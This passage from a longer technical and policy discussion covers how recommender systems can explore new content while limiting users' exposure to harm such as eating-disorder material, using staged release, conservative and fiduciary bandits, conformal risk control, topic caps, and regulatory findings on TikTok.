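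The platform could use a stricter classifier instead, but that usually means more false alarms. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier would block about 100,000 harmless uploads a day, or 11 for every harmful one.

| Set-up | Harmful views per day | Harmless uploads blocked at the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, then 500 views | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Stricter classifier (catches 95%, 3% false alarms), then 500 views | 250,000 | 300,000 |
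| Catches 90%, then 50 views and a second check that catches 80% | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Catches 90%, then 50 views and a perfect second check | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Even with a mediocre second check, staging does better than the stricter classifier on both counts. The false alarms matter because they affect some creators more than others. A video about recovering from an eating disorder shares much of its vocabulary and imagery with a video that promotes one, so a classifier will often confuse them.

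Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes. At a minute per video, reviewing the 109,000 or so flagged uploads would take about 230 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the 9.9 million uploads that pass would take more than 20,000. But most new videos attract little interest and don't need to be shown more widely. If 5% of the uploads that pass do well enough to be shown to a larger audience, about 1,000 people could review those.

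Staging reduces the number of harmful views, but it doesn't make an exploratory video safer for the person who sees it. About one in 9,900 of the videos that pass the classifier is harmful, whether the platform shows each to 50 people or to 500. Someone who watches five exploratory videos a day would see a harmful one roughly once in five years on average. The risk is uneven, though, because recommenders pick first viewers who seem likely to respond. The first 50 viewers of an extreme dieting video will probably include many people who already watch a lot about weight. For topics like this, a platform could instead choose the first viewers at random from adults.

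A small first audience also produces few reports. If each viewer of a harmful video has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 39% after 50 views and 99% after 500. The second check therefore needs a human reviewer or a better classifier, because counting reports isn't enough.

These figures assume an ordinary day. Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety and very probably resulted from, or caused, a significant increase in illegal or harmful content. Suppose harmful uploads rise tenfold and the classifier catches only half of them because the material is unlike its training data. Then 50,000 harmful videos get through. At 50 views each, that makes 2.5 million harmful views, five times as many as on an ordinary day without staging. During a crisis, it would make sense to stop exploring new uploads on the affected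 topics until reviewers catch up.

### Staged release in practice

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reviews videos in stages on Spotlight, its public video feed. Automated tools check each video before the app recommends it and keep checking it while it circulates. Once the video reaches a certain number of views, human moderators review it before it can reach a large audience. Snap doesn't publish that number, so outsiders can't estimate how many people see a harmful video before a moderator does.

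Many platforms already release videos in stages for commercial reasons. The "traffic pool" described earlier is one example, but it tests popularity, and a harmful video may pass that test easily. Releasing videos in stages limits harm only if someone also checks for harm between stages.

Mondaq's *Ofcom consults on additional online safety measures* reports that Ofcom proposed in 2025 that platforms should not recommend potentially illegal material until someone has checked it. Ofcom's *Statement*, published on 16 November 2026, recommends that certain services remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. The measure still has to go through Parliament.

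### Conservative bandits

Staged release limits the number of people exposed to each item. Theorists have approached the problem differently, by designing bandit algorithms that keep the losses from exploration within a guaranteed limit. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that, after every round t:

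μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The left side adds up the average rewards of the options chosen so far. μ₀ is the average reward of a default option, such as the existing website, and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose, here 0.1. The gap between the two sides is the exploration budget. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

1. An ordinary UCB algorithm proposes an option.
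2. The system calculates what the budget would be after choosing it, using a pessimistic estimate of every uncertain reward.
3. If the budget would stay at or above zero, the system chooses that option. Otherwise it chooses the default.

Suppose the default is comedy, with a watch fraction of 0.65. The required minimum is 0.585 per video, so each comedy video adds 0.065 to the budget. The pessimistic estimate for a completely unknown topic is zero, so trying it uses 0.585, and the system must show nine comedy videos to offset one trial. If the new topic does well, its estimate rises and the system can show it more often.

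Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets the constraint in every round with high probability, and that doing so adds regret proportional to 1/α. A simpler method, which builds up the whole budget before exploring, can multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 15 in the comedy example. In simulations with five options, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB without the constraint.

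*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to systems that use features of the user and the item, which is closer to how recommenders work. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the same fallback to a baseline policy and proposes less cautious algorithms.

These methods do what the imaginary company wants, but they offer little protection against harmful content. With watch fraction as the reward, a dieting video at 0.70 adds 0.115 to the budget, nearly twice as much as a comedy video, while an astronomy video at 0.40 uses up 0.185. The constraint therefore limits how many astronomy videos the system can show, and showing dieting videos raises that limit.

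A better reward would fix that problem, but the more basic one is that the constraint limits an average. If nine recommendations in ten are the default and the tenth is the worst possible item, the total is exactly 10% below the baseline, which is within the company's limit. Allowing only one worst-case outcome in a million would require an α of one in a million. The system would then have to show 999,999 default items before each trial of an unknown one, so exploration would practically stop.

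Percentages of a baseline are also easier to interpret for revenue than for welfare. Welfare has no natural zero as revenue does, so the meaning of "10% below the baseline" depends on where the designer sets zero. And if the system adds up rewards over many users, other people's gains can hide one person's losses.

### Fiduciary bandits

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, set a limit for each user separately. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has a duty to act in a client's interest. Their main condition, called ex-ante individual rationality, applies to every user at every stage of learning:

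expected reward of the recommendation ≥ expected reward of the default

Both sides are calculated from everything the system has learned so far. If the system chooses at random among several items, the left side is the average over that choice. A stricter condition, ex-post individual rationality, requires every item that might be chosen to be at least as good as the default in expectation. The strictest requirement would be to recommend whatever currently looks best for the user, which would leave almost no room for learning.

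The researchers give an example with three options whose values are unknown whole numbers. The first is worth anything from 0 to 30, the second from 0 to 20 and the third from 0 to 10, so their averages are 15, 10 and 5. Each option has the same value for everyone, and one trial reveals it. The first user gets option 1, the default. What the system may do next depends on the value it finds:

- **More than 10.** The system can never explore, because both other options have lower expected values.
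- **5 or less.** The system can try both of the others.
- **8, for example.** The system can try option 2. It can't recommend option 3 alone, but choosing option 2 with 60% probability and option 3 with 40% gives an expected value of exactly 8. The stricter condition rules out option 3 completely.

Exploration ends after the first user about 65% of the time. If option 1 turns out to be worth 12, there is a 38% chance that option 2 is better, but nobody will find out. Bahar and colleagues designed an algorithm that approaches the best average reward possible under their main condition as the number of users grows. However, the condition can greatly reduce the average reward. In an extreme case with ten options and a top reward of 10, a system without the condition could achieve at least 6.3 times the average reward. In a milder case, where rewards are evenly spread and the default is only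 slightly better than the other options, the condition reduces the average reward by at most an eighth.

This is a much better standard than a limit on total reward, because the platform can't justify a bad recommendation to one person by pointing to benefits for others. But it still allows rare, severe harm. If a harmful video lowers welfare by 50, as in the earlier example, and one video in 9,900 is harmful, the risk lowers the expected welfare of an unfamiliar video by only 0.005, which would hardly ever change the decision.

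The guarantee also depends on how accurate the system's estimates are. In the earlier example, an exploratory video was worth +0.27 to the average user and −0.18 to someone recovering from an eating disorder, while familiar comedy was worth +0.2. The condition would protect the person in recovery if the system used that person's own risk, but if it used the average, it would show them the exploratory video. A real platform also can't learn from one trial what a dieting video is worth to everyone, because the same video can be harmless to one viewer and dangerous to another.

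Designers could keep the benefit of the fiduciary standard by adding a separate limit on the probability of severe harm, using a pessimistic estimate for each user. A high average reward could then no longer make up for a dangerous recommendation.

Rules that guarantee every user some exposure to each category need exceptions for categories that can harm particular users. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) propose that each user's probability of seeing a category should be at least γ times the average across all users, so that everyone sees some of what interests other people. They show that this rule spreads the burden more fairly than a simpler one. But if dieting makes up 4% of the average feed and γ is 0.5, the platform must give every user at least 2% dieting videos, including people recovering from eating disorders.

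### Safe learning for new items

Bandit algorithms learn during use, so they can make many poor recommendations early on. Another approach is to train a new recommender on old logs and release it only if the logs suggest that it will perform well enough. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, study how to do this when the catalogue includes items that the old system never showed. They call a recommender safe if:

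probability (average reward > C) ≥ 1 − δ

C is the lowest acceptable average reward, which they set at 95% of the old system's, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Their first method, Safe OPG, trains on half of the log and uses the other half to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the new recommender's reward. If the estimate is below C, training pushes the recommender to copy successful choices from the log. If it is above C, training pushes less in that direction.

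The researchers tested this on a simulation built from a million MovieLens film ratings, with 800 films that the old system could recommend and 200 new ones. Safe OPG never broke the limit, while conventional methods often did, some when the old system was good and others when it was mediocre or poor. But Safe OPG hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the old system did worse than choosing at random.

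This is because the lower estimate weights each logged response, as described in the section on algorithms, and new items have no logged responses. Any recommendations that the new recommender moves to new items therefore count as earning nothing. With a limit of 95%, a recommender that otherwise performs like the old one could give new items at most 5% of its recommendations.

The second method, DEPSUE, releases several recommenders one after another and applies the limit to their average reward. Suppose the old system's reward is 1, the limit is 0.95, and the first release earns 1.05. The second can then earn as little as 0.85, which leaves more room for new items. After four releases at 1.05, the fifth could fall to 0.55. Users of the fifth release could therefore get much worse recommendations because earlier users got better ones.

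For a harder test, Kiyohara and colleagues used Wiki10-31K, a collection of about 20,000 labelled documents. They treated documents as users and labels as items, with 8,000 old items and 2,000 new ones, and ran each method 30 times. The table gives results for a poor and a near-optimal old system:

| Old system | Method | Runs that broke the limit | Reward (old system = 1) | Share of new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
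| Poor | Conventional learning | 30 of 30 | 0.837 | 16.7% |
| Poor | Old system plus 5% random new items | 0 of 30 | 0.992 | 5.0% |
| Poor | Safe OPG (one release) | 0 of 30 | 1.094 | 9.1% |
| Poor | DEPSUE (five releases) | 0 of 30 | 1.032 | 10.8% |
| Near-optimal | Conventional learning | 30 of 30 | 0.563 | 13.1% |
| Near-optimal | Old system plus 5% random new items | 0 of 30 | 0.978 | 5.0% |
| Near-optimal | Safe OPG (one release) | 0 of 30 | 1.038 | 1.1% |
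| Near-optimal | DEPSUE (five releases) | 2 of 30 | 0.968 | 2.4% |

The researchers write that DEPSUE satisfied the constraint perfectly, but it broke the limit in two of the 30 runs with the near-optimal system, which is within the failure rate they allowed. The simplest method follows the old system 95% of the time and otherwise shows a random new item. DEPSUE earned more reward and explored more than this method when the old system was poor, but the simple method earned more, explored more and broke the limit less often when the old system was near-optimal. A large platform that has tuned its recommender for years is probably closer to the second case, so showing a small share of random items from a screened pool may serve it better than DEPSUE.

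"Safe" here means that the average reward doesn't fall too far. In the researchers' example, the reward is whether someone listens to a recommended song. Neither experiment measured harm, and a harmful item that people liked would have made a recommender look safer. The method is useful for protecting the general quality of a service, and platforms should describe it that way.

### Conformal risk control

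A more direct approach is to limit the rate of unwanted items. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, do this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past errors to choose a cautious threshold. The recommender gives each item a score and removes items that score below a threshold λ. The risk is the fraction of a user's recommendations that the user flags as unwanted. To keep the expected risk at or below α, the platform takes n users' lists that it did not use for training and finds the lowest λ for which:

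[n / (n + 1)] × observed risk + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 lists and a target of 1%, the observed risk must be no more than about 0.90%. The small margin allows for the chance that the next user's list is worse than those in the sample. The guarantee works with any recommender, but it needs three assumptions:

- New cases resemble the sample, in the sense that mixing them together would not change the statistics.
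- Raising the threshold never increases the risk.
- The strictest threshold brings the risk down to the target.

In the Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues used, about 29% of users had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once during a month in 2022. After further filtering, the researchers analysed 7,601 of these users, who had watched videos 56 million times. Even in this group, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and over 95% flagged fewer than one in 100. Flagged and unflagged videos had similar watch-time patterns, so watch time would not have revealed which videos people objected to. About 8% of the users saw a video again after flagging it.

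The main experiment covered 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and lists of 20 recommendations. Removing low-scoring videos kept the rate of flagged items at or below the target but left some lists short. The researchers filled the gaps with videos that the user had already watched and not flagged. This preserved more of the ranking quality than removal alone, although both approaches lost some relevant new videos. Some users flagged a replacement only on the second viewing, which was enough to break the guarantee on the rate of flagged items. Excluding videos that the user had skipped immediately the first time fixed this.

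These replacements are the opposite of exploration. The filter may also remove exploratory items first if it uses a relevance score, because unfamiliar videos often score low. De Toni and colleagues point out that the score could instead be the predicted probability that a user won't flag the item. They also suggest community-curated lists as an alternative source of replacements. To keep exploring, a platform could score items by the risk of a flag and replace those it removes with unfamiliar videos that reviewers have checked.

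The method has further limits for harm in new uploads, which may not resemble the old ones in the sample, especially in a crisis. The guarantee is also an average over users, so some people can get far more unwanted videos than the target. In the experiment, users who flagged a lot strongly influenced the shared threshold, which made the filter stricter than necessary for everyone else. The researchers suggest setting individual thresholds where there is enough data.

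Guaranteeing a very low rate of harm also requires a very large sample. Even if nobody flags anything in a sample of 1,000 lists, the formula can't guarantee a rate below about 0.1%. A guarantee of one in a million would require 999,999 lists with no flags.

The most serious problem is that many harms are never flagged. If users flag only one harmful video in 20, a feed could be 20% harmful and still meet a target of 1% flagged. As with satisfaction surveys, the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to object. A platform could reduce this problem by having trained reviewers rate a random sample of exploratory videos and using their ratings in place of flags. The guarantee would then cover harm as reviewers judge it, but they would have to judge each video without knowing who will watch it.

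### What counts as harmful

The best safeguard depends on the kind of harm, since some kinds are visible in the item itself and others depend on who sees it or how often.

| Kind of content | Who can identify it | How to limit the first exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Databases, classifiers and reviewers | Block it, or hold it until someone has checked it |
| Against the platform's rules | Classifiers and reviewers | Remove it, or leave it up but don't recommend it |
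| Unwanted by this user | The user | Use the user's settings and past flags, with a limit such as conformal risk control |
| Harmful only when repeated | Nobody, from one item alone | No first-exposure limit works |

Illegal content is the simplest case in principle, because no amount of user interest justifies recommending it. For legal content, the rules can depend on the user's age. Ofcom (2026) explains that under the UK's Online Safety Act, services must not make pornography or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders available to under-18s. Other harmful material, such as violent content and dangerous challenges, must not be "pushed to children in their feeds". A platform therefore needs to know whether a user is a child before it chooses an exploratory item for them.

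Under Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility*, some content may stay on Snapchat but reach only friends, subscribers or other limited audiences. This makes false alarms less damaging, because a creator whose harmless video fails the check can still show it to their followers. It also lets the platform set a stricter standard for exploration than for hosting. British regulators have asked for something similar for children. *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports a senior Ofcom official's statement that platforms must take a more "precautionary" approach that goes beyond content already flagged as harmful.

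No rule can cover everything a particular person doesn't want to see. Pregnancy videos may delight one user and hurt another who has just had a miscarriage, and a reviewer would rightly approve them for both. The platform can learn this only from the user, so the first exposure may be unavoidable unless it asks beforehand. Asking about a few sensitive topics at sign-up would prevent some of these cases but would make sign-up longer.

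Checks on individual items can't prevent harm that comes only from repetition. A single video about losing weight can be legal, within the rules and welcome to the viewer, so a reviewer is right to approve it and the viewer has no reason to flag it. If the feed then shows forty more, each may pass the same checks even though together they can harm the viewer.

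## Keeping one exploratory view from becoming a stream

When the hypothetical user watches most of a dieting video, the log records only how long they watched, not why. They may be curious, worried about their weight or too tired to swipe. The system treats the viewing time as interest and shows more dieting videos. If the user watches those as well, the topic's share of recommendations rises again, and the system collects more data about dieting and less about everything else.

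The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 2026) describes the same loop, in which the feed recommends more of a type of content as a user interacts with it more. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that the system treats repeatedly watching or liking weight-loss videos as "positive signs of interest". TikTok disputes these preliminary findings.

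### How quickly a topic can take over

Suppose dieting starts at 2% of the feed. The user watches 70% of the average dieting video and 50% of the average video on anything else. After each session, the system multiplies the topic's odds (its share divided by the share of everything else) by the ratio of the two watch fractions:

new odds = old odds × 0.70 / 0.50 = old odds × 1.4

The odds start at 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. After ten sessions they are 29 times as high, at 0.59, a share of 37%. After 15 sessions the share is 76%. If each session has 50 videos, the user sees one dieting video in the first session and about 35 in the fifteenth, for a total of roughly 190 over the fifteen sessions. The share never rises by more than nine percentage points between sessions, so the user may not notice the change.

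The same rule removes astronomy, which would serve this user best. Astronomy has a watch fraction of 0.40, so its odds shrink by a fifth each session, and a 2% share falls to 0.2% after ten sessions.

Real systems don't use this formula, and people tire of topics, which would slow the growth. But the example makes remedies easier to compare. The table shows dieting's share of the feed under three remedies, which the following sections explain.

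| Sessions | No remedy | Damped response | Cap at 10% | Renewed exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 76% | 10% | 29% |

### Giving less weight to viewing time

The damped system multiplies the odds by the square root of 1.4, about 1.18, instead of 1.4, so dieting has only about 10% of the feed after ten sessions. But damping only doubles the time the topic takes to reach any given share, and any multiplier above 1 eventually fills the feed. Damping is useful if something else happens in the meantime, such as a survey or a review of the user's recent feed. It also makes people wait twice as long for more of a new topic they love, but it slows the decline of topics with low watch fractions, so astronomy still has 0.7% of the feed after ten sessions.

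A platform could instead discount viewing time on exploratory items. If it counts only 70% of that time, dieting's watch fraction falls from 0.70 to 0.49, just below the rest of the feed, and the topic stops growing. But astronomy's falls from 0.40 to 0.28, so it disappears even faster. The discount makes sense only if the platform has other evidence, such as survey answers, that can make a good topic grow. The platform also has to decide when a topic stops being exploratory, because ending the discount after ten views, for example, only delays the loop until then.

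### Asking before a sensitive topic grows

Another option is to hold a sensitive topic at its starting share until the user asks for more. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of on viewing time. A like is a poor sign that someone wants more of a topic, because people also like videos to encourage a friend or because the joke was good. A question such as "Would you like more videos about dieting?" would be clearer.

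The disadvantage is that few people respond, as with surveys and feedback buttons. If 5% do, the other 95% never get more of the topic, including those who would have benefited from it. That would be a bad policy for astronomy but may be a good one for dieting, so the platform needs a list of sensitive topics. But someone developing an eating disorder may answer yes, so for the riskiest topics a request should raise the limit without removing it.

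### Caps and dispersion

Capping a topic's share of recommendations is the most reliable way to stop that share from growing. With a 10% cap, the user sees about 60 dieting videos over 15 sessions instead of 190. The cap also reduces viewing by a fifth, because the user watches 65% of the average video when 76% of the videos are about dieting, and 52% when only 10% are.

A percentage cap also lets heavy users see more videos on a topic. Someone who watches 400 videos a day could see 40 about dieting under a 10% cap. Since the harm comes from repetition, a limit on the number per day or week would be better for sensitive topics. The platform also has to group related topics. Martin mentions "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend, which Commission officials described as seemingly harmless in isolation. If dieting, fitness and these two topics each had a separate 10% cap, the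 four together could fill 40% of the feed.

Dispersion spaces out similar videos. This prevents unbroken runs, which a cap alone allows, since a 10% cap on 50 videos permits five in a row. Dispersion limits the total only if the spacing is wide. A rule against two dieting videos in a row still lets them fill half the feed, while a rule allowing one in any ten limits them to 10%. Dispersion also doesn't change what the system has learned, so if dieting still has the highest predicted score, the system will put a dieting video everywhere the rule permits.

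*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that TikTok disperses some topics, including borderline extreme dieting and fitness, sexual content and mental health narratives. In its 2024 risk assessment, quoted by Amnesty International, TikTok acknowledges that concentrated content about extreme dieting and body image may harm wellbeing even when it breaks no rule. However, Chapman and Steinberg found few details in TikTok's assessments about whether its safeguards work. For example, the 2025 assessment reports that 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered keywords or hashtags, but this figure doesn't show what they saw afterwards.

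The Commission considers TikTok's dispersion ineffective. The Next Web reports that TikTok withheld a 2021 safeguard against floods of harmful content from 10% of its US users, so the company should be able to measure the effect of at least one such change. It would help if platforms published the largest share and the longest run of each sensitive topic that users saw, with and without dispersion, because averages would hide the users with the most exposure.

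### Exploring away from a dominant topic

A platform can also respond to a growing topic by exploring other topics. In the table's last column, once dieting passes 20% of the feed, the system replaces a fifth of the dieting videos with unfamiliar ones from a screened pool, and the next session starts from the lower share. Dieting settles at 30% of the feed, where the replacements cancel out its growth and take up about 7.5% of the feed. If the system replaces only a tenth of the dieting videos, dieting settles at 65%, or at 35% if the system also uses a damped response.

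This remedy can find something better for the user, whereas a cap alone might just fill the freed places with comedy. But many of the replacements won't suit the user, and the system must not judge the rest by watch fraction alone, or it will pass over astronomy again. The remedy is also slow. A limit of 30% may be reasonable for celebrity gossip, but it is far too high for extreme dieting.

For ordinary topics, damping and renewed exploration are probably enough, since the main risk is boredom. Sensitive topics need a fixed limit as well.

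### When recommendations change what people want

So far, the user's tastes have stayed the same while the system's response to them grew. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study recommendations that also change the user's tastes. The researchers, from Cornell, Meta and Northeastern University, assume that the platform filters perfectly and never recommends a harmful item. Users can still find harmful items elsewhere. In each round, the user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and chooses from everything available, on or off the platform. The platform tries to maximize:

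P(click) − λ × P(harm)

P(harm) is the probability that the user ignores the recommendations and then chooses something harmful. The platform gives this probability a weight of λ.

Chee and colleagues prove that if tastes are fixed, the best policy is to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click. Adding a penalty for harm then doesn't change the feed, however large its weight λ, because the platform can affect harm only by getting clicks, which keep the user from looking elsewhere.

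This changes once tastes move towards what people consume. The model represents each user and item by a list of numbers, called a profile, and updates the user's profile after every choice:

new profile = β × inherent profile + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current profile

The inherent profile describes what the user is naturally drawn to. In the experiments, β is 0.15, and α is 0.5 for harmless items and 0.25 for harmful ones.

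In an invented example, comedy is at 0, fitness at 1 and extreme dieting at 3 on a single scale, and the user starts at 0. One fitness video moves the user to 0.5. A user who watches only fitness videos settles at 0.5 / 0.65, or about 0.77, where the pull of the videos balances the pull of the inherent profile. The model calculates an item's appeal as e^(item × user), so extreme dieting was as appealing as comedy at the start, but its appeal is now e^(3 × 0.77), about ten times comedy's. The user is therefore much more likely to choose a dieting video when looking elsewhere, even though the platform never showed one.

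Chee and colleagues calculate clicks and harm at a profile's stationary point, where it stops changing. Tastes and choices determine each other, so the researchers start with a guess and recalculate until the profile settles. They prove that this finds a single answer if the profiles are small enough. With the experiment's settings, that condition would hold only if every film initially appealed to a user almost equally, but the simulated profiles settled anyway.

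The researchers' method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would shift the user's settled tastes, then adjusts the recommendations to improve the objective. A shortcut is to choose the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, work out where those tastes will settle, and repeat. This can fail badly because it treats tastes as fixed each time it chooses recommendations, so λ again has no effect.

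They tested it in simulations based on MovieLens ratings, with 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or drug use. The platform recommended one film at a time, and λ was 100. The table gives the probabilities of a click and of harm for three of the genres:

| Genre | New method | Shortcut | Assuming fixed tastes | Random films |
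|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.0% / 5.5% | 77.4% / 7.0% | 77.8% / 7.1% | 48.7% / 16.2% |
| Sci-fi | 81.2% / 3.7% | 74.2% / 5.5% | 74.9% / 5.4% | 38.5% / 12.9% |
| Fantasy | 64.9% / 3.4% | 66.2% / 3.4% | 60.3% / 4.0% | 22.3% / 8.2% |

Across the five genres, the new method reduced harm by about 15% to 31% compared with assuming fixed tastes, and also got more clicks. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is relative to random recommendations, which are easy to beat. For fantasy, the new method barely improved on the shortcut.

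Random recommendations did worst because people ignored them and looked elsewhere. This is a reason to avoid dull exploration, but only if the feed is safer than where they look instead. If the dieting stream is in the feed, ignoring the recommendations may be the user's best option.

The researchers also chose how fast tastes move instead of estimating it from behaviour, and real tastes may move much less. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed just under 9,000 people recommendations on a site resembling YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term polarizing effect on political attitudes. A habit of watching dieting videos could develop differently from a political opinion, and over months instead of days, but the result is a reason not to take the model's numbers literally.

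The model implies that a platform should judge a harmless video partly by what it leads users to watch next. The platform can measure this through exploration, by showing fitness videos to a random group of users and checking whether they later watch more videos about extreme dieting than similar users who did not see the fitness videos.

### When a harmful pattern comes back

Removing a topic from the feed may not keep it away. Suppose a user complains about dieting content, and the platform responds with a 50% penalty that cuts the topic's multiplier from 1.4 to 0.7. If the penalty then halves every week, the multiplier is 1.05 in the second week and about 1.23 in the third, so the topic is growing again by the second week. Systems of this kind relax a penalty when they detect no new harm, but the penalty may be what is preventing the harm.

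Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, calls this return "replay" and proposes a test for it with three phases:

1. **Exposure.** A piece of content spreads for 500 steps, and the system receives reports of harm after a delay.
2. **Decay.** The content is absent for 200 steps, long enough for temporary penalties to fade.
3. **Replay.** The same content returns for another 500 steps, with the visible conditions reset to what they were at the start.

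The recommender can't learn during the test, and the researcher erases its internal memory before the replay, so only records kept by the surrounding platform remain. The main score is the content's peak reach in the replay divided by its peak reach in the exposure phase, so a score of 1 means the pattern has fully returned.

Hiremath's remedy keeps two records for each region, which in a recommender could be a topic or a community. A "trace" rises when harm occurs and then fades. A "scar" grows whenever the trace passes a threshold, and it stays. The platform multiplies the probability of content entering a region by:

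e^(−trace − 2 × scar)

It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a scar of 0.5 and no remaining trace, the weight is 0.37. If a platform applied this weight to dieting in every session, the multiplier of 1.4 would become about 0.52, so the topic would shrink each time it returned.

The experiments used artificial networks in which content spreads from node to node, and some of the nodes are sensitive. These are the results for networks of 250 nodes:

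| System | Replay score | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for delayed harm | 1.01 | 96% |
| Sees the trace and scar, but content spreads as usual | 0.98 | 96% |
| Blocks risky actions | 0.78 | 82% |
| Trace and scar limit the spread | 0.33 | 82% |
| Same system, with the limit switched off during replay | 0.91 | 82% |

The last row is good evidence that the limit itself caused the improvement. The high scores for the other systems are less surprising, because the test erases a recommender's memory and then checks whether the recommender behaves differently. A real platform would normally keep that memory. The recommender could also choose among only three ways of releasing content, so it had few ways to avoid the sensitive nodes. The test involved no real recommender or users, and content spreading through a network isn't the same as a topic growing in one person's feed.

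Something similar happens on TikTok. Northeastern University (2026) describes tests in which accounts pressed "not interested" on a topic and later stopped pressing it. The topics came back at different speeds, and cooking returned quickly. Martin also reports the Commission's finding that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The earlier arithmetic suggests why. If a refresh puts dieting back at 2% but the user's viewing and the system's response stay the same, the topic reaches 37% again within ten sessions.

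If the system attributes a harm to the wrong topic, a permanent scar will keep suppressing that topic. Hiremath also warns that persistent limits could become a tool for censorship. A slowly fading scar scored 0.38, almost as well as a permanent one, but the rate matters a lot. After 200 steps, a scar that keeps 99.9% of its strength at each step still has 82%, while one that keeps 95% has almost none. A platform could let scars fade over months and ask the user before restoring a sensitive topic.

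### Interests and communities that caps break up

The main objection to these remedies is that a stream of similar videos is sometimes what a person needs. An amateur astronomer may want a feed that is 80% astronomy and find a rule that adds cookery videos a nuisance. The problem is more serious for someone recovering from an eating disorder, who may depend on other people's experience. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) found that videos under recovery hashtags contain personal stories, coping strategies and community support.

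Harmful and helpful videos often share a topic. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found TikTok communities devoted to recovery and body positivity, but also videos that could promote eating disorders. Users evade moderation with misspellings and even the name of the singer Ed Sheeran, because "ED" is also short for "eating disorder". Yet *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* describes the videos under the singer's hashtag as mostly about recovery and mental health awareness. A platform that capped the hashtag would therefore also restrict videos that help the people it meant to protect.

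Finer categories would help. *Tied In on TikTok* (2026) separates content that encourages eating disorders, content that shares experiences of them, and content about recovery. Suppose a user would otherwise see 100 videos about eating disorders, of which 70 support recovery and 30 encourage the illness. A cap that lets through ten at random leaves about seven recovery videos and three harmful ones. A classifier that labels each kind correctly 90% of the time, and removes whatever it labels harmful, also leaves about three harmful videos but keeps about 63 recovery videos.

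The real categories are harder to separate than they look from these numbers. The study's harmful category includes dieting and exercising to reach a goal, which many healthy people do. And a long run of recovery stories may keep a person's attention on the illness. TikTok warns of a similar problem in its risk assessment, where it says that concentrated content can reinforce "a negative personal experience". A generous limit on recovery videos may therefore be better than no limit.

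Platforms can also apply caps only to videos the user did not ask for. The astronomer could lift the cap on astronomy with one setting, and a person in recovery could still follow creators and search for their videos. This answers most of the objection for people who have already found a community. It helps less for those who haven't, because they may not know what to search for. Exploration is valuable for them, so the cap should leave enough room for recovery videos to appear.

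Somebody still has to decide which topics to limit and how to separate recovery content from harmful content. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that the people a recommender affects should share authority over its goals, design and evaluation, instead of just giving feedback on what engineers have built. Here that would include people in recovery, clinicians and the creators whose videos the platform might limit. These groups won't always agree. Ekstrand and colleagues also expect such work to start with small systems, because no manageable group can represent the whole world. But people in recovery are likely to recognize mislabelled videos that an engineer would miss.

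## Giving users control over exploration

Caps, dispersion and screening all leave the decision with the platform. A user who wants more astronomy and no dieting could also tell the system directly, if it offers a way to do so and acts on the answer. Existing controls range from rejecting one video to replacing the platform's ranking. Platforms designed few of them with exploration in mind, so some increase it and others turn it off. The table lists the controls from least to most user control.

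| What the user can do | Examples | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an item | "Not interested" on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram | Can end an experiment but not start one |
| Reset the history | TikTok's feed refresh, clearing YouTube's watch history | Makes nearly everything exploratory for a while |
| Add or remove topics | TikTok's Manage Topics, Instagram's Your Algorithm | Steers exploration towards or away from a topic |
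| State wishes in plain language | Requests on Threads and Facebook | Steers it more precisely |
| Set how adventurous the feed is | A slider tested on the film site MovieLens | Changes how far the feed strays from the familiar |
| Choose a different ranking | Chronological feeds | Usually switches exploration off |
| Use an outside provider's ranking | Custom feeds on Bluesky | Depends on the provider |

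Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings updated in March 2026, shows that most controls reduce exploration. Depending on the app, people can snooze suggested posts for 30 days, hide posts that contain certain words, or switch to a chronological feed of accounts they follow. They can also name new topics, but no setting on the list lets them request more unfamiliar material in general. The closest is Blend, which builds a shared feed from the videos Instagram suggests to each of several friends, and so can introduce them to one another's interests.

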